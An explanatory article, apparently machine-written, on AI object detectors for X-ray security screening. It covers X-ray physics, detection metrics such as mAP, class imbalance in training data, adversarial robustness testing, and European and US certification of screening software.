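# Adversarial robustness and class imbalance in security-screening object detectors

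## How screening detectors read an X-ray image and how they are scored

Security staff at airports, stations, ports and public buildings search X-ray images of bags and parcels, under time pressure, for prohibited items such as firearms and knives. An object detector is a computer model that helps with this search. It takes an image and returns boxes, each with a class label ("knife") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Current detectors are mostly neural networks trained on thousands of images on which people have marked the right answers. Two weaknesses matter a good deal in security work. Detectors tend to miss items that were rare in their training images, a result of class imbalance, and someone who tries to mislead them can sometimes succeed, which is the problem of adversarial robustness.

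Most public research on the subject uses X-ray images of baggage. *Towards Automatic Threat Detection* (Akcay and Breckon, 2020) lists sixteen datasets, fifteen of baggage and one of cargo. The task is harder with cargo. Rogers, Jaccard and colleagues (2016), in *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security*, give the volume of a 40-foot container as 67.6 cubic metres, against 0.063 for a cabin bag, so a handgun takes up a tiny part of a very cluttered image. They also note that academics struggle to get access to commercial cargo scanners. A third kind of screening uses body scanners to find items under clothing. Most of these scanners use millimetre waves that reflect off the body, so the physics below does not apply to them.

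### From beam to picture

An X-ray tube sends a beam through the bag to a row of sensors on the far side. Whatever lies in between absorbs or scatters part of the beam, and the picture is a map of how much gets through. For a single material and a single beam energy the relation is the Beer–Lambert law:

I = I₀ · exp(−μx)

Here I₀ is the beam's intensity before it enters the material, I is its intensity at the sensor, x is the thickness of the material along the beam, and μ is the linear attenuation coefficient, which measures how strongly each centimetre of the material weakens the beam. If a slab lets half the beam through, a slab twice as thick lets a quarter through. The coefficient depends on the material's density, the atomic number of its elements, and the energy of the X-rays. The US standards institute NIST publishes tables of μ divided by density for 92 elements and 48 compounds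 and mixtures.

When one object lies behind another in the beam, their exponents add: I = I₀ · exp(−(μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂)). The fractions of the beam they let through therefore multiply, so an object that passes 50% and one that passes 20% together pass 10%. In *A Logarithmic X-Ray Imaging Model for Baggage Inspection*, Mery and Katsaggelos (2017) take the logarithm of the image so that foreground and background add, which lets simpler methods separate them.

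The main difference between an X-ray image and an ordinary photograph is that overlapping objects in an X-ray both contribute to the same pixel, whereas in a photograph the nearer object blocks the one behind it. It is impossible to tell from the pixel's value alone how much each object contributed. A thin piece of steel and a thick stack of paper can produce the same value.

The formula is a simplification. *Analysis of beam hardening streaks in tomography* (2025) notes that nearly all conventional X-ray sources emit a wide range of energies, and that μ varies with energy differently for each material. A real reading is therefore a sum of many such exponentials, each weighted by how much of the beam has that energy and how well the sensor detects it. The formula also leaves out scatter from one pixel into its neighbours.

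Dual-energy scanners use this dependence on energy by measuring the same bag with a low-energy and a high-energy beam. *XSeg* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference between the two images to the two processes that cause most of the attenuation below about 200 keV. The photoelectric effect, which matters most at low energies, grows roughly with the cube of the atomic number and falls with the cube of the energy. Compton scattering, which dominates at higher energies, falls only in inverse proportion to the energy and hardly depends on the element. A metal therefore stands out from a plastic far more in the low-energy image than in the high-energy one. Because the thickness is the same in both images, dividing the logarithm of one reading by the logarithm of the other cancels it for a single material, leaving a ratio that helps identify the material.

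The scanner converts its estimates of density and effective atomic number into colours through a look-up table, commonly orange for organic matter, blue for metals and green for materials in between. Where objects overlap, the colour reflects the mixture and may match neither object. Gao and colleagues also show that public datasets from different machines have visibly different palettes. These differences matter for detectors because most treat the coloured image as an ordinary photograph (Hossain, Mahin and colleagues, 2026, *CRaFT-XDet*) and do not work from the two underlying measurements.

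Computed tomography (CT) removes much of the overlap problem. A CT scanner measures the bag from many directions and computes a three-dimensional volume made of small cells (voxels), each with its own attenuation value. Two objects that fall on the same pixel in a single projection occupy different voxels, and an operator can rotate the volume to view it from another side. Wang, Bhowmik and Breckon (2020) write in *On the Evaluation of Prohibited Item Classification and Detection* that airports were adopting CT partly because passengers could then leave laptops and liquids in their bags. But CT is slower and much more expensive. Cani, Diou and colleagues (2025) report in *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* that the vast majority of screening equipment in operation still produces flat images, and most research also uses flat images.

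### From picture to alarm

When a dual-energy scanner images a bag containing scissors, the coloured picture first enters the detector's backbone, the part of the network that computes features. Its early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and its later layers respond to combinations of these, such as two blades that cross at a pivot. The backbone produces a set of coarse grids laid over the picture, and each cell holds a list of numbers describing its region. Because X-ray collections are small, developers rarely train a backbone from scratch. Cani and colleagues started theirs from networks already trained on large collections of everyday photographs.

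The second step is to propose candidate boxes. Many detectors place reference boxes, called anchors, at every cell of the grids, in several sizes and proportions. Nearly all of these cover nothing of interest. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN uses a small network to discard most of the candidates, then examines the rest more closely. One-stage detectors, such as RetinaNet and the YOLO family, are faster because they score every position in a single pass. Recent YOLO versions predict boxes without anchors. A third family, named after its first member, DETR, uses a transformer to predict a limited set of boxes for the whole image at once.

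The detector then gives each candidate a score for every class and makes small corrections to the edges of its box. The usual training does not guarantee that a detection with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being right, so a user who wants to treat scores as probabilities has to check them against results.

At this point, the scissors probably have several slightly shifted boxes around them. Most detectors remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the remaining boxes. In a tightly packed bag, the procedure may treat the boxes around two crossed knives as duplicates and delete one. The bag still raises an alarm, but one knife has no box. DETR-type models skip this step because they are trained to predict exactly one box per object.

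Finally, the system applies an alarm threshold, showing boxes that score above it on the screen and dropping the rest. Wang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9 to compute precision and recall for their CT detectors. With a lower threshold, a detector finds more items but also raises more false alarms.

These screening systems leave the decision to a person. In the usual arrangement for cargo, as Rogers and colleagues describe it, the software adds boxes with labels and confidence scores to the image, the operator looks at it, and anything suspicious goes to physical inspection. Cani and colleagues find that human operators still do most of the inspecting. The operator may therefore catch an item that the detector misses, though an operator who has come to rely on the boxes may well look less carefully at an image without any. Regulators decide how much of the work of clearing bags certified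 software may take over.

A detector's score depends largely on the images used to test it, and the choice of network matters less than one might expect from the number of papers proposing new ones. Cani and colleagues ran ten detectors on six public datasets, and no family of detectors scored best on all of them. Among the seven general-purpose models, the average score (mean average precision, explained below) ranged from 0.78 to 0.83. Yet YOLOv8 scored 0.90 on one dataset and 0.55 on another, where the test images came from a different scanner than the training images.

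### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Evaluation starts from four counts. A true positive (TP) is a prohibited item that the detector flags, and a false negative (FN) is one it misses. A false positive (FP) is an alarm with no such item behind it, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless bag that passes without an alarm. Three ratios follow:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are correct.
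- Detection rate, or recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of prohibited items that the detector flags.
- False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless bags that it flags.

Precision and detection rate can be calculated per box or per bag. The false-alarm rate only makes sense per bag, because there is no way to count the places in an image where the detector correctly drew no box. A test set without harmless bags therefore cannot be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. OPIXray, a widely used set of knife and scissor images, has this limitation because every image contains a prohibited item.

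Precision also depends on how common the items are. Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. On a test set of 1,000 bags with an item and 1,000 without, it raises 900 correct alarms and 50 false ones, for a precision of about 95%. At a checkpoint where 10 bags in 10,010 contain an item, the same detector raises 9 correct alarms and 500 false ones. Its precision drops below 2%, and most of the operator's work becomes dismissing its alarms.

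An evaluator counts a predicted box as correct if it is close enough to the true box. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1, separate boxes score 0, and the common requirement is at least 0.5. A box of the right size that sits 20% of its width too far to the right and 20% of its height too low has an IoU of 0.47, so it counts as an error even though any operator would find the item from it. In three dimensions, the same shift along each axis lowers the IoU to 0.34. Wang and colleagues set their limit at 0.1 for this reason, so their CT scores (about 0.88 for handguns and 0.76 for bottles) are not directly comparable with scores on flat images.

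### Mean average precision

Precision and detection rate both change with the alarm threshold, so researchers use average precision (AP) to score a single class with one number that does not depend on the threshold. The evaluator sorts all boxes of that class by confidence, lowers the threshold step by step, and plots precision against recall. AP is the area under this curve, AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr, where p(r) is the precision at recall r.

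For example, suppose a test set contains four knives and the detector returns five boxes labelled "knife". Ranked from most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1 at each of the first two correct boxes and 0.75 at the third, because three of the first four boxes are right. The detector misses the fourth knife, which counts as 0. AP is the mean of these four values, (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69.

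Mean average precision (mAP) is the unweighted average of AP over all classes. Two versions are common: mAP50 requires an IoU of at least 0.5, while mAP50:95 averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and so rewards tight boxes. The two scores can differ widely. Cani and colleagues measured an mAP50 of 0.87 and an mAP50:95 of 0.41 for the same YOLOv8 model on OPIXray. For screening, mAP50 seems closer to what an operator needs, since a slightly loose box still points to the right part of the bag.

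Because mAP is an average over classes, it can hide poor performance on one of them. A detector that reaches an AP of 0.92 on five classes and 0.30 on a sixth has an mAP of (5 × 0.92 + 0.30) / 6, or about 0.82, the same as a detector that reaches 0.82 on every class. If the sixth class is a type of firearm, the first detector is unfit for its job, but its mAP does not show this. mAP also does not give more weight to more dangerous items.

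Published results show milder versions of this. In *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues (2019) tested a RetinaNet model that had an mAP of 0.83, with an AP of 0.89 on firearms, 0.86 on firearm parts and 0.73 on knives. They attributed the low knife score to imbalance in the training data and to the difficulty of telling a knife from the clutter around it. The second explanation seems better, since the dataset had 3,207 images of knives and only 1,204 of firearm parts, which scored higher. A class with a low AP is worth investigating, but the cause may not be a shortage of examples.

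Detection accuracy can also vary within a class. In the comparison by Cani and colleagues, guns were among the easiest items to detect in one dataset (SIXray) and among the hardest in another (PIDray), which includes deliberately hidden items. A detector can therefore do well on a class on average but still miss items in that class under certain conditions, such as an unusual angle or a crowded bag.

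Another limit of mAP is that it summarises performance across all thresholds, while a deployed system uses only one. Checkpoint operators need to know how many knives a detector finds at the false-alarm rate they can tolerate, and this can differ between two detectors with equal mAP.

### Two ways to fail

Training data for screening detectors tend to have a long tail, with thousands of images for a few common classes and only a handful for each of many others. Errors on the rare classes barely affect the total error that training reduces, so the finished model may do badly on them, and a test set drawn from the same source will contain too few examples to show it. A detector can also fail because someone deliberately chooses an input that it gets wrong. They can alter the image data (an adversarial perturbation) or place a physical object in the bag that misleads the model when scanned (an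 adversarial object), and researchers have demonstrated both in tests. More ordinary data will eventually expose failures on rare classes but may never expose failures caused by deliberate manipulation, because a detection rate measured on ordinary bags is an average over inputs that nobody chose to defeat the detector.

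## Planning an assessment of a screening detector

These two kinds of failure call for different tests, so anyone assessing a detector needs a plan before testing starts. One published assessment comes from Advai, a UK firm that sells tests of AI systems. According to DASA's *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, the UK government's Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA) began funding the firm in 2020, at first to develop attacks on vision and language models and defences against them.

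### The Advai case

*Assuring Computer Vision in the Security Industry* (Carruthers, 2023) describes Advai's work for a confidential client in the industry. The client's object detector needed to find a variety of objects in busy, low-quality images and to withstand manipulation. Carruthers does not say whether the images came from X-ray scanners or ordinary cameras, so the case may apply to baggage screening only by analogy.

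Advai looked for weaknesses in the data, the model and the "packaging", which seems to mean the software and hardware around the model. It screened the labelled training data for imbalances. It used out-of-sample tests to measure how far disturbances reduced the model's ability to recognise objects, and adversarial tests to examine how someone might extract information from the system or attack it.

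The OECD's *Advai* page, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, distinguishes out-of-sample tests from adversarial tests. Out-of-sample tests change images in rare but natural ways, such as camera noise, odd lighting or rotation. Adversarial tests search for the subtle changes that do the most damage. Advai claims that adversarial tests are also a reliable way to assess robustness to natural disturbances, but the page gives no results to support this. A model that withstands tiny pixel changes may still fail on images from another scanner.

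In the client's data, Advai found problems of balance and representation, and misleading labels that lowered the model's performance. The model was also vulnerable on some objects and situations outside the range of its training data. Finally, Advai found information that could let users reverse engineer the model or work out the business logic behind it. Carruthers lists these recommendations:

- Augment the training data in ways that could make the model more robust.
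- Handle more edge cases and label "no-class" objects, presumably harmless things that belong to none of the model's classes, as part of better labelling in general.
- Add "scope modelling", so that the system recognises situations it was not built for.
- Secure the AI's "physical container", probably the device that holds the model, to keep data and analyses confidential.

Rebalancing is not on the list, although dataset balance is among the problems. Augmentation could serve the same purpose if it adds examples of the rare classes.

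Carruthers does not report detection rates before or after the changes, the number of classes, or whether the client took the advice. The account also comes from the firm that did the work. It describes what an experienced assessor looked for and advised, but gives no evidence of whether the advice worked.

On the OECD page, Advai is more open about limits. It says that its tests do not cover every possible attack, especially new ones, and that greater resilience may reduce accuracy. It also says that the client needs a new assessment whenever it updates the model or introduces new data, and that the recommended changes may require more computing power. The possible loss of accuracy is the most serious limit for screening, because a checkpoint may well be worse off with a model that is harder to mislead but finds fewer ordinary knives.

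### Five decisions to make before testing

The case gives an assessor areas to examine but no pass mark. In *AI Security Assurance*, Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025) propose a more general framework that separates the "target of evaluation" (the components being assessed) from the "assurance target" (the measurable goals they have to meet) and from the test methods. They describe the framework as conceptual and have not yet validated it. Still, it is sensible to set the goals before choosing the tests, because a pass mark set after seeing the results is likely to be one the detector has already met.

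An assessor can begin with the operating conditions, which include the scanner model, the software version, what passengers take out of their bags, and what staff see on the screen. The European Civil Aviation Conference, or ECAC (2025), also counts the trays as part of a tested configuration because they could affect detection. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/111* (2020) requires a manufacturer to supply a "concept of operations" that sets out how to use the equipment, and both testing and daily use must follow it.

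A reviewer should ask for results from the same configuration that the site will use, and then for an acceptance test on site. CASRA, a Swiss research centre, surveyed ten vendors for its *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023) and found that some run no acceptance test because they are confident that the software works as intended once installed. Most of the ten also said that the software needs no calibration of its own. They may be right for scanners of one model, but Cani and colleagues saw a much lower score on images from a different scanner, which is a good reason to check.

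The second decision is which items the detector has to find. The list should name specific types rather than only broad classes, since a detector can score well on "knives" overall and still miss one type nearly every time. It should also include items that were rare or absent in training. In *Impact of Security Measures on Safety*, a 2024 study for the European aviation safety agency (EASA), CASRA researchers point out that a model may raise no alarm for a threat it was not trained to identify. For each type on the list, a reviewer needs the number of different physical items in the test, the number of scans and the detection rate, with an assurance that none of those items appeared in the training images. If the developer has not trained the model on a listed type, the plan should state who or what is supposed to find it instead.

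The plan should next consider the attacker's access. Advai's adversarial tests alter trusted image data, but a passenger can normally influence only what goes through the scanner. Results on altered files therefore apply mainly to people who can reach the image stream, such as an insider or an intruder on the network. Assessing the threat from passengers requires tests with physical objects. Who has access also depends on where the software runs. CASRA found software that runs on the scanner itself, on a separate computer, on a central server and, from one vendor, in the cloud. Satisfactory evidence would include a list of who can obtain the model, send it images or read its confidence scores, along with white-box or black-box tests that match that access. The test report should give the detection rate on the same items without manipulation and name the kinds of attack that the testers did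 not try.

The fourth decision is what miss and false-alarm rates to accept for each type of item, at the alarm threshold the site will use. Vendors' figures help little with this. The vendors that answered CASRA's question reported detection rates above 80%, and often above 90%, for almost all categories, with false-alarm rates between almost zero and 10%. CASRA treats these figures as rough estimates that cannot be compared, because each vendor used its own test items.

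The limits also determine how many scans the test needs. A detector that misses a share m of some type of item has a probability of (1 − m)ⁿ of finding the item in all of n independent scans. For m = 5%, this probability falls below 5% at n = 59, so 59 scans without a miss would be reasonable evidence that the true miss rate is below 5%. But a good detector would often fail this test; one with a true miss rate of 2% would pass only 30% of the time. A longer test can allow a few misses without making a bad detector more likely to pass. In each row below, a detector with a true miss rate of 5% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

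| Scans of one item type | Misses allowed | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% |
| 181 | 4 | 70% |
| 311 | 9 | 90% |

With twenty types of item, the last row adds up to 6,220 scans. The calculation also assumes that the scans are independent, but ten scans of the same knife in the same bag are not independent. Rare items are therefore hard to test as well as hard to learn, because the tester has to find enough different examples. Harmless bags are much easier to find. If 50 out of 1,000 raise an alarm, the estimated false-alarm rate is 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points.

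How many misses are acceptable depends on what people do with the images. If an operator views every image, they may still find an item that the detector missed. With "alarm-only viewing", operators see only the bags that raise an alarm. Suppose that a detector misses 10% of items and an operator would catch half of those. The checkpoint then misses 5% of items if an operator views every image, and 10% with alarm-only viewing. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) allows alarm-only viewing for cabin bags. When an airport uses explosive detection equipment, either a screener views each image or certified software analyses it. CASRA researchers, in their EASA study, considered it premature in 2024 to rely on algorithms alone.

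Finally, the plan should specify what triggers a new test. Advai names model updates and new data. Other good reasons include a new scanner, new trays, a change in what passengers take out of their bags, a new item on the list and a newly published kind of attack. A reviewer would want a log of such changes, with the detection rate for each type of item before and after, because an update can raise the average while making detection of one type worse. The software should at least stay the same between updates. All the vendors in the CASRA survey expected to keep their models fixed in operation. CASRA explains that a model that kept learning in operation might learn never to raise an alarm, since that would minimize its penalty when hardly any bag contains a prohibited item.

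The passage of time is itself a reason to retest a detector, since equipment may change even when nobody updates it. In *Aviation Security* (2019), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) urged the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to make sure that its screening technologies still meet detection requirements after deployment. GAO later testified to Congress that TSA had faced challenges in doing so consistently.

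### Official testing in Europe

ECAC runs the joint laboratory programme that European states use to test security equipment. Its *CEP implements testing of APIDS and EVD* (2023) reported that five centres in Germany, the Netherlands, the UK and France would test APIDS, the software that detects prohibited items automatically.

ECAC describes a full test as having up to three phases. A small scoping test shows whether the system is good enough to justify the cost of further testing. If it isn't, the manufacturer may change it once. The main statistical test then compares the system with the standard, and an exploratory test measures other things that suggest how it might perform in operation. The manufacturer trains the testers beforehand but is not allowed to attend the test.

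ECAC requires a full test for new hardware and uses a lighter process for changes that do not affect detection. A change to the detection software alone can go through a "simulator re-test", in which the new version analyses raw data recorded in an earlier full test of identical hardware. This makes comparison between versions fair and cheap, but if the original recordings held few examples of an item, the retest will be as uninformative about that item as the original test was. Results have no expiry date, and a system stays on ECAC's public list until the standard it met becomes obsolete.

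Much of the rest is secret. The regulation provides for three APIDS standards but leaves the details to a separate decision, and ECAC classifies the performance requirements as confidential. Manufacturers hear their provisional results orally, with codes instead of threat names. ECAC tells only the manufacturer when a system fails, so outsiders cannot work out a pass rate from the list.

It is therefore not public whether ECAC tests rare items separately, how many of each it uses, or whether it includes manipulated scans. ECAC publishes a table of what testers discuss with manufacturers for seven other categories of equipment, but the table has no entry for APIDS. For explosive detection systems, it includes an exploratory test with partial shielding, so testing in at least one category involves concealment. An assessor can ask the national authority what it can share, but should not treat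 a place on the list as evidence about rare items or manipulated scans.

ECAC does not certify equipment either. Each state decides whether to approve a system, although a good result makes it eligible for the "EU Stamp" that new installations normally need. ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* states that an evaluation is valid only for the exact configuration on the list. The list that ECAC (2026) updated on 28 July has two entries for APIDS, both at Standard 1. One is SeeTrue's software, version 41.11.0, on two closely related CT scanners from Analogic and Rapiscan. The other is Smiths Detection's software on its own HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX.

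The Smiths entry shows how quickly a configuration can change. It first appeared on ECAC's (2026) list of 10 April, covering one scanner model, one algorithm version and three trays. By the end of July it covered two models, two versions and six trays. An airport that bought the system in April would need to check which version it is running now.

### Official testing in the United States

TSA writes its own detection standards. According to GAO, they specify the items a technology must detect, a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate. The plan above involves much the same decisions. The standards also tie approval to a specific configuration. Jeffrey Quinones, a systems engineer at the Department of Homeland Security, wrote in a letter that a federal laboratory had compared the detection performance of a modified Smiths scanner with that of the original. He confirmed certification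 only for the "as-tested" configuration with a named software version.

Testing can continue at airports. SeeTrue reports that its alarm-only software was evaluated in a laboratory under a May 2023 agreement, then assessed in the field at Nashville's airport. This order is good because testers can control what goes into the bags in the laboratory, then see how the software performs on real bags at the airport. As with ECAC, though, public accounts of TSA testing omit the required rates and whether the tests cover rare items and manipulated scans.

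Two companies announced TSA certification for prohibited-item software in the summer of 2026. SeeTrue (2026) described its software as the first AI product certified for the Analogic scanner, and said that several US airports in World Cup host cities had installed the software. Smiths Detection announced "Level 2AB" certification, which it said confirms that its software meets TSA's most rigorous standard for detecting explosives, so it is unclear what the certificate covers for guns and knives. TSA does not appear to have publicly confirmed either announcement, so a buyer should ask the agency for the certificate and the configuration it covers.

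European announcements are easier to check. SeeTrue's claim of "ECAC APIDS Approval" and the "ECAC certification" in a release from Smiths Detection (2026) both match entries on ECAC's list, but "approval" and "certification" are stronger claims than ECAC makes.

### Two airports in 2026

In January 2026 the operator of Frankfurt Airport announced that APIDS software was in use in all its terminals, on more than 50 Smiths Detection CT scanners. According to Passenger Terminal Today, the software marks prohibited items in carry-on bags, and security staff make the final decision about each one. The German Interior Ministry and the Federal Police jointly defined the certification requirements.

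Frankfurt's approval seems to have come by this national route. SeeTrue's was the only software on the list that ECAC (2026) published on 7 January, and the Smiths scanner was not added until April, months after the announcement. The Netherlands has also used a national process. Its security coordinator approved the Smiths software after tests by TNO, one of the centres in ECAC's programme, according to Passenger Terminal Today. Verifying what Frankfurt is using therefore means asking the German authorities as well as checking ECAC's list. The announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it is evidence that a large airport trusts the software enough to use it, but little evidence of how well the software works.

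On 1 July 2026, Maastricht Aachen Airport began using a different kind of system, which screens more than 1,800 pieces of hold baggage an hour, again with CT scanners from Smiths Detection. Passengers cannot reach their hold baggage during a flight, so automated screening of these bags looks mainly for explosive devices, and operators usually see only the bags that raise an alarm. Although the Maastricht system is an example of how far automation has gone in hold baggage, it is not evidence that software can find knives in cabin bags.

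Passenger Terminal Today reports that ECAC certified the hardware and algorithms. ECAC's list for hold-baggage explosive detection systems, which is separate from its list for APIDS, would show whether this configuration met a standard. The article also describes "self-learning" algorithms and an additional detection layer that can keep learning new materials and concealment methods without hardware changes. It does not specify whether ECAC tested the configuration with that layer, or who retests the layer after it changes. The airport should be able to answer both questions from its retest log.

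## Finding the items a detector has seen too rarely

Official tests don't show how well a detector finds rare items, so an assessor has to look for weak spots in the training data and in the detector's results. In *Imbalance Problems in Object Detection*, Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2019) count an uneven distribution as an imbalance problem only if it affects performance. This restriction is useful because some uneven distributions do little harm.

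In screening data, harmless bags far outnumber bags with prohibited items, and some classes of item are much more common than others. Within a class, most of the images may come from a few angles, a few scanners or fairly tidy bags. The detector's candidate boxes are also imbalanced, since nearly all of them cover background. Each of these imbalances can cause misses in a different way, and collecting more images of a rare class does not fix them all.

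### Harmless bags and prohibited items

*SIXray* (Miao, Xie and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known public dataset in which prohibited items are realistically rare. It contains 1,059,231 X-ray images from several subway stations, of which only 8,929 (0.84%) contain a prohibited item. A model that called every bag harmless would be right on 99.2% of these images but would never find a prohibited item. Miao and colleagues point out that ordinary training biases a network towards this answer, which lowers its detection rate.

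To study the effect, they made three subsets. SIXray10 and SIXray100 contain all 8,929 images with items, plus ten and a hundred times as many harmless ones. SIXray1000 keeps only 1,000 images with items and adds all 1,050,302 harmless ones. In each subset, 80% of the images were for training and 20% for testing. The training images had labels for the classes present but no boxes, so the networks learned to judge whether an image contained, say, a knife anywhere. These are the average precision (AP) scores for ResNet50, a common type of network:

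| Class | Count in SIXray | SIXray10 | SIXray100 | SIXray1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pliers | 3,961 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Gun | 3,131 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Wrench | 2,199 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Knife | 1,943 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Scissors | 983 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

It is tempting to read the falling scores as damage done in training, but some of the fall is just arithmetic. The test images have the same imbalance as the training images, and precision depends on how common the items are. Take a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and give it a million bags:

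| Bags with an item | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (a balanced test) | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 0.84% (all of SIXray) | 7,980 | 49,580 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

If one bag in 10,000 contained the item, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01% for half of its alarms to be correct.

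The SIXray subsets change the training ratio and the test ratio together, and SIXray1000 also has far fewer items to learn from. Testing all three models on one common set of images would have separated these effects. The results still suggest that imbalance hurts some classes much more than others, since most of the score for pliers was lost but most of the score for guns remained.

It is also unclear how rare prohibited items are in practice. Miao and colleagues give 1 in 1,000 as an example of a real-world frequency, but they also describe SIXray100, where the frequency is about 1 in 100, as very close to real conditions. The frequency must depend on the site and what it prohibits, since far more passengers carry scissors than guns. It is therefore safer to compare detectors by detection rate and false-alarm rate, which do not depend on prevalence, and then use the site's own estimate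 of prevalence to work out how many alarms staff will face.

A dataset can also have too few harmless bags. *Towards Real-World Prohibited Item Detection* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced another large dataset, PIDray, whose first edition had 47,677 images, all containing a prohibited item. *PIDray* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) added 76,809 images without any, for a total of 124,486, and compared the same detector trained with and without the harmless images. Including them reduced how often the detector was wrong about whether an image contained a prohibited item from 21.4% to 4.8%. Mean average precision (mAP) rose only from 0.632 to 0.637, so it did not reflect most of the improvement.

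Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to mainstream training schemes, which by default discard every image that has no bounding box. A developer can therefore collect a million images of harmless bags and train on none of them. An assessor should ask how many harmless images the training actually used.

### Common and rare item classes

Training repeatedly adjusts the detector's parameters to reduce its errors, and the gradient gives the direction and size of each adjustment. *Equalization Loss v2* (Tan, Lu and colleagues, 2020) explains how common classes come to dominate the gradient. It treats the detector's final layer as a set of yes-or-no classifiers, one for each class. Let pⱼ be the score that the classifier for class j gives an object. If the object belongs to class j, training pushes the score up with a strength of 1 − pⱼ. If it belongs to any other class, training pushes the score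 down with a strength of pⱼ. An image of pliers therefore raises the score for pliers and lowers the score for hammers.

If nⱼ of the N objects in the training data belong to class j, the ratio of upward to downward pushes is nⱼ / (N − nⱼ). SIXray has a sixth class, hammers, with only 60 of the 12,277 objects across all six classes. The hammer classifier therefore gets one upward push for every 204 downward ones, compared with one for every two for the pliers classifier.

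Suppose the network has not yet learned to distinguish hammers and gives every object the same hammer score p. The pushes balance when 60 × (1 − p) = 12,217 × p, which gives p = 0.005, so every object, including the hammers, gets a hammer score of about 0.5%. The same calculation for pliers gives 32%. Real hammers can only score higher once the network learns features that distinguish them, and it has very few examples to learn from. Until then, hammers score far below any sensible alarm threshold and the operator sees no box.

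*Equalization Loss for Long-Tailed Object Recognition* (2020) calls the downward pushes "discouraging gradients". Tan and colleagues measured them on LVIS, a collection of everyday photographs with 1,203 classes. Over a whole training run, the ratio of upward to downward pushes was about 1 for common classes and close to zero for rare ones. *The Equalization Losses* (2022) reports the same pattern on other long-tailed datasets, and a ratio near 1 for every class on more balanced data.

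A standard detector's AP fell from 0.27 on classes with more than 100 training images to 0.12 on classes with 11 to 100, and to 0.00 on classes with ten or fewer. Training for three times as long raised the last figure only to 0.02. These results come from photographs, and X-ray images may behave differently, but the argument about gradients does not depend on how the images were made.

The SIXray scores only partly fit this account. Scissors had the fewest examples and the lowest scores, but wrenches scored much lower than knives despite having more examples. Pliers were the most common class, yet they lost more AP between SIXray10 and SIXray1000 than any other. Some classes are probably harder to tell from the ordinary contents of a bag, and a larger share of harmless bags would hurt those classes most.

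### Background inside the detector

*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) gives 1 to 1,000 as an example ratio of object boxes to background boxes when training one-stage detectors. Each background box is usually easy to classify and adds little to the total error, but there are many of them.

The usual measure of error for one box is −log(p), where p is the probability the detector gives to the right answer. A background box correctly rejected with 99% confidence adds about 0.01, while a knife given a probability of 10% adds 2.3. A thousand such background boxes add 10, more than four times as much as the knife, so training can reduce the total error more by slightly raising the detector's confidence on background than by teaching it to find the knife. As a result, the detector scores real items too low, and those with the weakest scores are the first to drop below the detection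 threshold.

Oksuz and colleagues point out that foreground-background imbalance does not depend on how many examples of each class the dataset contains, so an auditor cannot find it by counting images. *Foreground-Background Imbalance Problem in Deep Object Detectors* (2020) attributes it to the large number of places a detector has to search. The imbalance has to be corrected during training, and most modern detectors already include a way to do this.

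### Conditions within a class

A detector can do badly on some images of a class even when it has seen plenty of examples of that class. Suppose 95% of the knife images show fairly tidy bags, where the detector finds 97% of the knives, and the other 5% show very cluttered bags, where it finds 40%. The overall detection rate for knives is then 94%, which looks fine. But someone trying to get a knife through will choose a cluttered bag, so the average is a poor guide to performance in the cases that matter most.

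The PIDray dataset includes one such condition, deliberate concealment. Its images come from airports, subway stations and railway stations, and were taken with three scanners from different manufacturers. The researchers placed prepared items from twelve classes in volunteers' bags: guns, knives, bullets, batons, handcuffs, hammers, wrenches, pliers, scissors, lighters, sprayers and power banks. The test images with items are divided into an "easy" set with one item per image, a "hard" set with several, and a "hidden" set in which someone deliberately concealed the item. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Cascade R-CNN, a standard two-stage detector, had an mAP50:95 of 0.71 on the easy set, 0.61 on the hard set and 0.49 on the hidden set.

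Isaac-Medina, Yucer and colleagues, in *Seeing Through the Data*, looked for patterns in what detectors miss. They trained six detectors of different designs on each of three datasets: PIDray, OPIXray (the set of knives and scissors introduced in *Occluded Prohibited Items Detection*, 2020) and a subset of SIXray. They then measured each bounding box's area, distance from the centre of the image and ratio of width to height, and compared these measurements for missed items and false alarms with those for all items in the training and test sets.

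Size mattered most in whether a detector missed an item. For every detector on every dataset, the missed items had a smaller median area than the test set as a whole. An item's position in the image made no clear difference, and its proportions seemed to matter only on OPIXray. Transformer-based detectors did best overall, and the gap widened when items were hidden. On PIDray's hidden set, the best detector had an mAP50 of 0.77 and the worst 0.57, compared with 0.91 and 0.81 on the easy set.

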